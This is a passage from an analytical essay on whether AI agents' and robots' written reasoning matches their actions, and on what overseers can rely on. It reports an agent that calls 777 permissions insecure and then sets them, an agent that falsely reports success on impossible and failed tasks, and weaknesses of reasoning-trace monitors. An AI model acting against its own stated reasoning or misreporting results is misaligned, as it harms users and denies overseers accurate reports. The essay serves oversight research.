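In ignored reasoning, the agent writes a good reason not to do something and then does it. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) calls this a thought-action disconnect. In one example, a user asks for help protecting confidential files but tells the agent to set their permissions to 777, which gives everyone full access. The model, o4-mini, writes that this is insecure and that another setting would be safer, then types the insecure command.

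They identified it by reading the agents' runs and do not say how often it happened. Their headline figure of 80.8 per cent, an average for nine models on 90 tasks, is how often agents set out to pursue a goal they should have questioned, whether or not their text raised an objection.

Even the example is only a partial mismatch. The warning had no effect, but just before typing the command, o4-mini also wrote that if the user still wanted 777, the next step was to run it, so the action matched the last step in the text.

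Kumar and colleagues automatically detected a related fault, which they call a say-do gap. It occurs when the agent's text contains one of 16 phrases that suggest trouble or a new plan, such as "different approach", but its action repeats one of the previous three. In a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run has the higher rate of say-do gaps about 69 per cent of the time. The amount of text the agent wrote predicted failure better, at 80 per cent on the same measure.

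The method can count a say-do gap even when an agent's words and actions don't contradict each other. One of the 16 phrases, "instead of", appears in many ordinary sentences, and the method can treat clicks on two neighbouring buttons as the same action. The measure is better at showing that an agent is stuck repeating actions than at showing that its clicks don't match its words.

Instructions can also lead an agent to ignore its own reasoning. In Kumar and colleagues' system, the model that acts as the agent first checks whether a task is possible, and it judged seven impossible tasks to be possible. In four of them, the agent later wrote that the task was impossible but deferred to the earlier check, which it had been instructed not to question. It reported success on all seven, as it did in 64 of its 71 failures. In those four, the same model produced both the correct statement and the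 false report, so the false report was not due to a language system that lacked the information.

### Clicking on what the words get wrong

DF could not report the width of a block, but she used it to guide her hand. A computer-use agent would show the equivalent if it clicked accurately on something that it consistently described wrongly. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested for this directly.

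*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) sorts the steps that phone agents take by whether the reasoning and the action were each correct. One category, the reasoning gap, covers correct actions with wrong reasoning. This is close to a dissociation between verbal report and action, but some such cases will occur by chance. If an agent clicks correctly 80 per cent of the time and reasons correctly 70 per cent of the time, and the errors are unrelated, 24 per cent of its steps will combine a correct click with wrong reasoning. The reasoning is also about what to do next, which an agent can get wrong even when it sees the screen correctly.

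Dan's maps are another near match, because the models had to give positions as well as answer questions about the same scenes. Across all the questions, the three frontier models' answers agreed with their maps 70 to 75 per cent of the time. On questions about fitting through a gap where the picture was misleading, their answers and maps were almost unrelated (correlations between −0.18 and 0.23). When Dan gave the models their own maps back as text, they answered exactly as the maps implied. They could evidently use a map, but did not seem to use anything like one when answering from the picture.

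However, the maps were no more accurate than the answers, so they are not evidence that a model can point accurately while describing badly. Opus 5.5 outlined objects in the picture almost perfectly when that was its only task. But its mistakes were about distances between objects in the scene, and outlining an object doesn't require knowing how far away it is.

The edited ostrich would make a good direct test. Researchers could ask a model to click on every leg, and in a separate run ask how many legs there are, so that it could not count its clicks. Suppose it clicked on three legs in the edited picture but consistently answered "two", and clicked on only two legs in the normal picture. Its clicks would then reflect information missing from its answers, even though one network produced both.

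### Rewarding words that match the click

Some groups train agents to make their words and actions agree. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, separate the requirement that an agent's response be based on what is on the screen from the requirement that its action follow from its reasoning. They reward the agent for matching a reference action and, separately, for agreement between its reasoning and its action.

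After training, the agent's success on trap tasks rose from 13.88 to 80.21 per cent. These tasks test whether the agent acts without proper evidence. Part of the screen may be covered, or the instruction may not match the screen, and the agent should go back or stop. The agent had also practised on similar examples before it received any rewards, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the agreement reward.

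*PACT* (2026) warns that such a reward can teach a model to write a plan that justifies a wrong action. Its method keeps correct plans and trains the model to fix the action. In one example, an agent without this training writes that it will swipe down but moves the finger up. The wording may be part of the problem, since people scroll down a page by moving a finger up.

The reward that Hu and colleagues use could also encourage vagueness, because it gives a neutral score to reasoning too general to compare with the action. If that score is halfway between the scores for a contradiction and a match, an agent whose actions contradict its specific plans more than half the time would score higher on average by stating its plans vaguely.

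## What an overseer can rely on

A reward for agreement can make an agent's words match its clicks, but its supervisor still has to decide what the words can be used for. A delivery robot might write "pass left of the pushchair" and then plan its path along the pavement. A remote operator might use the sentence to predict where the robot will go, or rewrite it to send the robot to the other side. If the robot hits the pushchair, an investigator might use the sentence to explain why it went left.

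An operator can predict the robot's path from what it says if the two agree. If the robot nearly always passes on the side it names, the operator can plan around that, even if the sentence has no influence on the path. Correcting the robot by rewriting its sentence works only if the path depends on the sentence. An operator who types "stop" relies on the same dependence, whereas one who uses a separate brake needs only a good prediction of danger. If the operator wants to know why the robot went left, the sentence has to be faithful, meaning that it names what caused the robot to go left.

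Evidence that a model's text is reliable for one use does not show that it is reliable for another. An overseer could have used the driving model ORION's text to predict its speed but not to control it, because text telling it to stop made it speed up. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, propose that anyone who relies on a reasoning trace should publish a "licensing statement". It lists each link in the argument, such as the one from the trace to the output, as supported, unsupported or assumed. An unsupported link rules out any conclusion that depends on it. The paper's experiments were on question-answering language models, but the proposal suits robots equally well.

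### Five tests for one robot

Engineers can combine the methods from the robot and driving studies into one series of tests. Suppose they save 200 moments when the hypothetical delivery robot is about to pass an obstacle with room on both sides, and has named the obstacle and the side it will pass on. They also fix the random numbers the robot uses for planning, so that repeated runs match.

1. They put the robot's own sentence back, using the same method as for later edits. The path changes sides in none of the 200 moments. If it did change, the method itself would be disturbing the robot.
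2. They paraphrase the sentence. The path changes sides in 4 moments, or 2 per cent, which is the effect of wording alone.
3. They change the content by swapping "left" and "right". The path moves to the newly named side in 130 moments, or 65 per cent. Subtracting the effect of wording leaves 63 points.
4. They remove the named obstacle from the camera images and let the robot write a new sentence and plan a new path. It now goes straight on in 150 moments. When they erase an equally large patch of empty pavement instead, it goes straight on in 10.
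5. They compare the stated side with the actual side in ordinary runs, with no edits. In 1,000 new passes, the two match 940 times.

Agreement of 94 per cent is less impressive if the robot passes on the left 900 times out of 1,000, because an operator who always guessed "left" would be right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the text is correct for 880 of the 900 passes on the left and 60 of the 100 on the right. The robot then goes left in 880 of the 920 cases where it writes "left" (96 per cent), but goes right in only 60 of the 80 cases where it writes "right" (75 per cent).

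Li and colleagues met a similar problem when they used an AI monitor to judge, from a language model's reasoning, whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer. The monitor was right in all 22 cases, but so was a rule based only on the answer.

When an operator rewrites the sentence, the agent chooses the requested side only about two-thirds of the time, so an overseer can't rely on changing the text to stop the agent.

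Erasing the named obstacle usually removed the detour, so the robot's stated reason is usually right. In the other 50 moments, either the robot named the wrong thing or a second obstacle would have caused the same detour on its own. The engineers can tell which by erasing the second obstacle alone, and then both. They can also erase the named obstacle but keep the sentence that named it. If the robot still swerves around the empty pavement, the sentence is causing the detour.

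An investigator should not use the overall figure of 75 per cent to settle what happened in a particular accident. Repeating the removal test on that accident's recording would give much better evidence.

### Comparing words and paths while a car drives

An overseer cannot learn from tests on saved moments whether the sentence a model has just written fits the path it has just planned. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) compared text and path for Alpamayo 1.5, using 150 texts and planned paths from simulations of real roads. People first judged whether each text was true to the scene, safe and logical. Fifty texts failed, and 43 of those included a claim that the images did not support. Forty of the 52 texts about following the vehicle ahead passed, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes did.

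Of the 100 texts that passed, 26 came with a path that did not match the text. Seven of those 26 paths were dangerous, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

Yu and colleagues then had other AI models look for the mismatches. Given only the path's coordinates, these models often mistook a bend in the road for a sideways manoeuvre. When the researchers added the car's distance from the middle of its lane, Claude Opus 5.5 found 21 of the 26 mismatches instead of 18, and its false alarms fell from 15 to 4. This strengthens the case that bends caused some of the low agreement Manalu and colleagues found.

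Used as a danger alarm, the check with Opus 5.5 flagged seven of the nine dangerous paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. Two monitors that did not use the text did worse. One, which looked for unusual camera images, flagged at most three dangerous paths. The other, which gave a warning when another road user was within two seconds' reach, flagged four dangerous paths and 33 safe ones. Neither monitor examined the planned path, so the comparison does not show that reading the text works better than checking the path for collisions.

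A comparison with the text also misses any dangerous plan that the text describes accurately. In a separate set of 15 dangerous plans, the text accurately described five.

Dangerous plans should be much rarer on ordinary roads than in this benchmark. If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous and the alarm rates stay the same, the share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{0.001 \times \frac{7}{9}}{0.001 \times \frac{7}{9} + 0.999 \times \frac{18}{91}} \approx 0.004$$

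or about one in 250. The researchers chose their scenes for variety, so everyday driving would probably produce fewer false alarms. The rate would still have to fall a long way before a car could brake at every alarm. Someone would also have to automate the judgement of whether the text is true, which people made by hand in this study.

### Rewarding consistent explanations

Engineers can also try to train a model to write better explanations. Foutter and colleagues first asked whether explanations already improve when driving does. For 200 driving samples, an annotator compared the explanations an Alpamayo model wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned a more accurate path even when its explanation had stayed the same or become worse.

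Their strict condition for faithfulness concerns what happens when someone overwrites one step of the text:

$$p\big(a \mid \mathrm{do}(z_k = z_k'),\, o,\, z_{<k}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:K}}\big[\,p(a \mid z_K)\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is what the car observes, $z_1$ to $z_K$ are the steps of its text and $a$ is the path. The expression $\mathrm{do}(z_k = z_k')$ means that someone replaces step $k$ with $z_k'$. The right-hand side averages over the steps the model writes after the change, and the path depends only on the last step. In this study the three steps are a description of the scene, a reason and a manoeuvre. If someone changes the manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, whatever it observed.

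No practical car could meet this condition exactly, because "turn right" does not specify where the kerb is. The path has to depend on the images for the kerb's position.

Foutter and colleagues therefore train for consistency, which is easier to measure. They check whether the description fits the images, the reason fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the reason, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the reason. With $R(u,v)$ equal to 1 when $v$ fits $u$ and 0 when it does not, the score is

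$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

so a text scores 1 only if it passes all five checks.

They argue that a faithful text must be consistent with the path, because if each step comes only from the one before it, a path that contradicts the text must have had some other influence. A consistent text can still be unfaithful, since a model can rationalise a path that it computed directly from the images.

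The first half of this argument depends on the model reading the scene correctly. Suppose a car's model mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes "pedestrian ahead" and brakes because of that text. The description would fail a check against the images, even though it caused the braking.

Pinocchio, the critic that scores consistency, is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on judgements from Gemini 3.1 Pro. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, a driving model trained with Pinocchio passed all five checks 61.4 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for a model rewarded for explanations like an expert's and 43.4 per cent for one rewarded only for accurate paths. The researchers report these gains of about 4 and 18 points as improvements in faithfulness. The model trained with Pinocchio had a path error about 4 per cent higher than the model rewarded only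 for accurate paths.

Gemini also graded the results, so part of the gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts. The grades come from comparing texts with paths, so they measure how well the two agree but provide little evidence about whether one depends on the other.

The researchers also added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to images of 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio wrote about the hazard and planned a suitable response in 7.6 per cent of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is therefore a difference of about two scenes, and both models failed in more than 90 per cent of them.

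### Choosing the movement that fits the plan

Engineers can have a robot model propose several movements and carry out one that matches its plan, without retraining it. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write a plan and then sample ten movement sequences. They ran the sequences in copies of the simulator to predict how each would end, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the result fitted the plan. The robot carried out the first sequence that passed.

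The robot completed 94 to 97 per cent of familiar tasks. The model's plans for these tasks were reliable and most failures came from its movements, so better selection among sampled sequences could help. On new combinations of familiar tasks, choosing from ten sequences raised success by 15 percentage points over sampling one. When the researchers changed the background and the camera's viewpoint, success fell to 45 per cent, still more than 17 points above the next-best method.

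This method makes the robot's behaviour depend on its text even if the network that produces the movements does not use the text. If someone changes the plan, GPT-4o should accept a different movement, provided that one of the ten fits the new plan.

Wu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, where copies of the robot's own simulator could predict outcomes almost perfectly. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings. GPT-4o received only the first image of the episode and the predicted last image of each sequence, so a movement that put the soup in the basket but knocked over a glass that ended up out of view could pass.

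### The cost of obeying the text

Selecting movements that fit the plan does not help if the plan is wrong. The same problem affects any robot whose text steers it, because errors in the text affect its movements, as corrections do.

Suppose that the text and the images sometimes call for different actions. In a share $b$ of all moments only the text is right, and in a share $c$ only the images are right. If the robot follows the text in a fraction $d$ of these conflicts, its error rate differs from that of a robot that always follows the images by

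$$d\,(c - b)$$

Obeying the text therefore helps only if the text is right more often than the images when the two conflict. If $d$ is 0.65, $b$ is 1.5 per cent and $c$ is 4 per cent, obeying the text increases error by 1.6 percentage points. If a correction system reduces $c$ to 0.5 per cent, obeying the text reduces error by 0.65 points.

Inserted text freed Alpamayo 1.5 when it was stuck, but also made it hit pedestrians. DeepThinkVLA's text has little effect on its actions, so correcting the text helps little and false claims in it do little harm.

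Many of the mistakes in Alpamayo 1.5's text may also be harmless. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, 8 of the 50 paths with unreliable text were dangerous, compared with 9 of the 100 with reliable text. With so few cases, the difference is too small to show that unreliable text led to dangerous driving.

A robot can obey every correction and resist every mistaken instruction only if it can distinguish them using something other than the text. One solution is for the robot to use the text only to select among movements that a separate check has already found safe. The delivery robot's operator could then use text to send it left or right of the pushchair, but not into it.

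### Watching the movement directly

The most direct way to prevent a robot from colliding with something is to compare its planned path with the positions of things around it. This works even if the robot's text is false, missing or late.

Text can lag behind movement by design. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sped up a robot model by letting it act on saved text while it updated the text in the background. In simulation, the average time per step fell from 5.0 seconds to 0.69, and the success rate rose from 70.3 to 77.5 per cent. But the current movement may not have used the newest sentence an overseer can read. The robot would need to record which text each movement was based on.

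An overseer can also get information from a model's internal states. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) proposes lightweight probes for monitoring robot models while they run. A probe could reveal a failing grasp that is omitted from the model's text.

Even accurate text is useful only to a reader who can judge it. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three AI models some code, another model's security analysis of it, and the correct answer. Across all the models it judged, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It tended to accept coherent explanations, including one claiming a buffer overflow that could not happen. Two people given the same material agreed with each other moderately well.

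The main argument for reading text anyway is that a robot's movements reveal little about its goal. If the delivery robot sets off smoothly for the wrong house, its distance sensors will detect nothing unusual. The sentence "deliver to number 14" could expose the mistake before the robot arrives. DeepThinkVLA's text was likewise more accurate in naming objects than in stating whether the robot held them. An overseer could reasonably use such a robot's text to learn its goal, and measurements to learn how close it is to hitting something.

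An agent's text can also be wrong about its goal. When Grant and colleagues made a robot arm carry out a task other than the one in its instruction, text about its goal would probably have been wrong. Comparing a delivery robot's route with the delivery address would catch this kind of error even if the robot's text named the right house.

### What the rules require

Current rules for automated vehicles rely on documents, measurements and people. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must document how the system works and why it is safe, and report on its safety once it is in use. A remote operator may tell the vehicle to stop safely or, when the vehicle is stationary, confirm a manoeuvre it proposes, but may not drive it.

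A broader United Nations regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. According to UN News (2026), vehicles will have to carry a system that stores safety data for oversight.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, such a system should store time-stamped events, like switching automated driving on or off, and data about the vehicle's motion and sensors around a collision. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a working group agreed to make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. In the UK, Chen and Hynd (2025) write in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that these data are meant for monitoring safety and investigating incidents.

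The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and to let their overseers interpret, override and stop them. It also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system.

Under the requirements described here, a machine does not have to explain itself in words. An investigator could still use the camera images to check an explanation, by erasing the object the vehicle named and seeing whether its planned path changes. That test would also need the text the model wrote, the exact version of the model and any random numbers it used, so a manufacturer that wants to rely on its vehicles' explanations should store those too.
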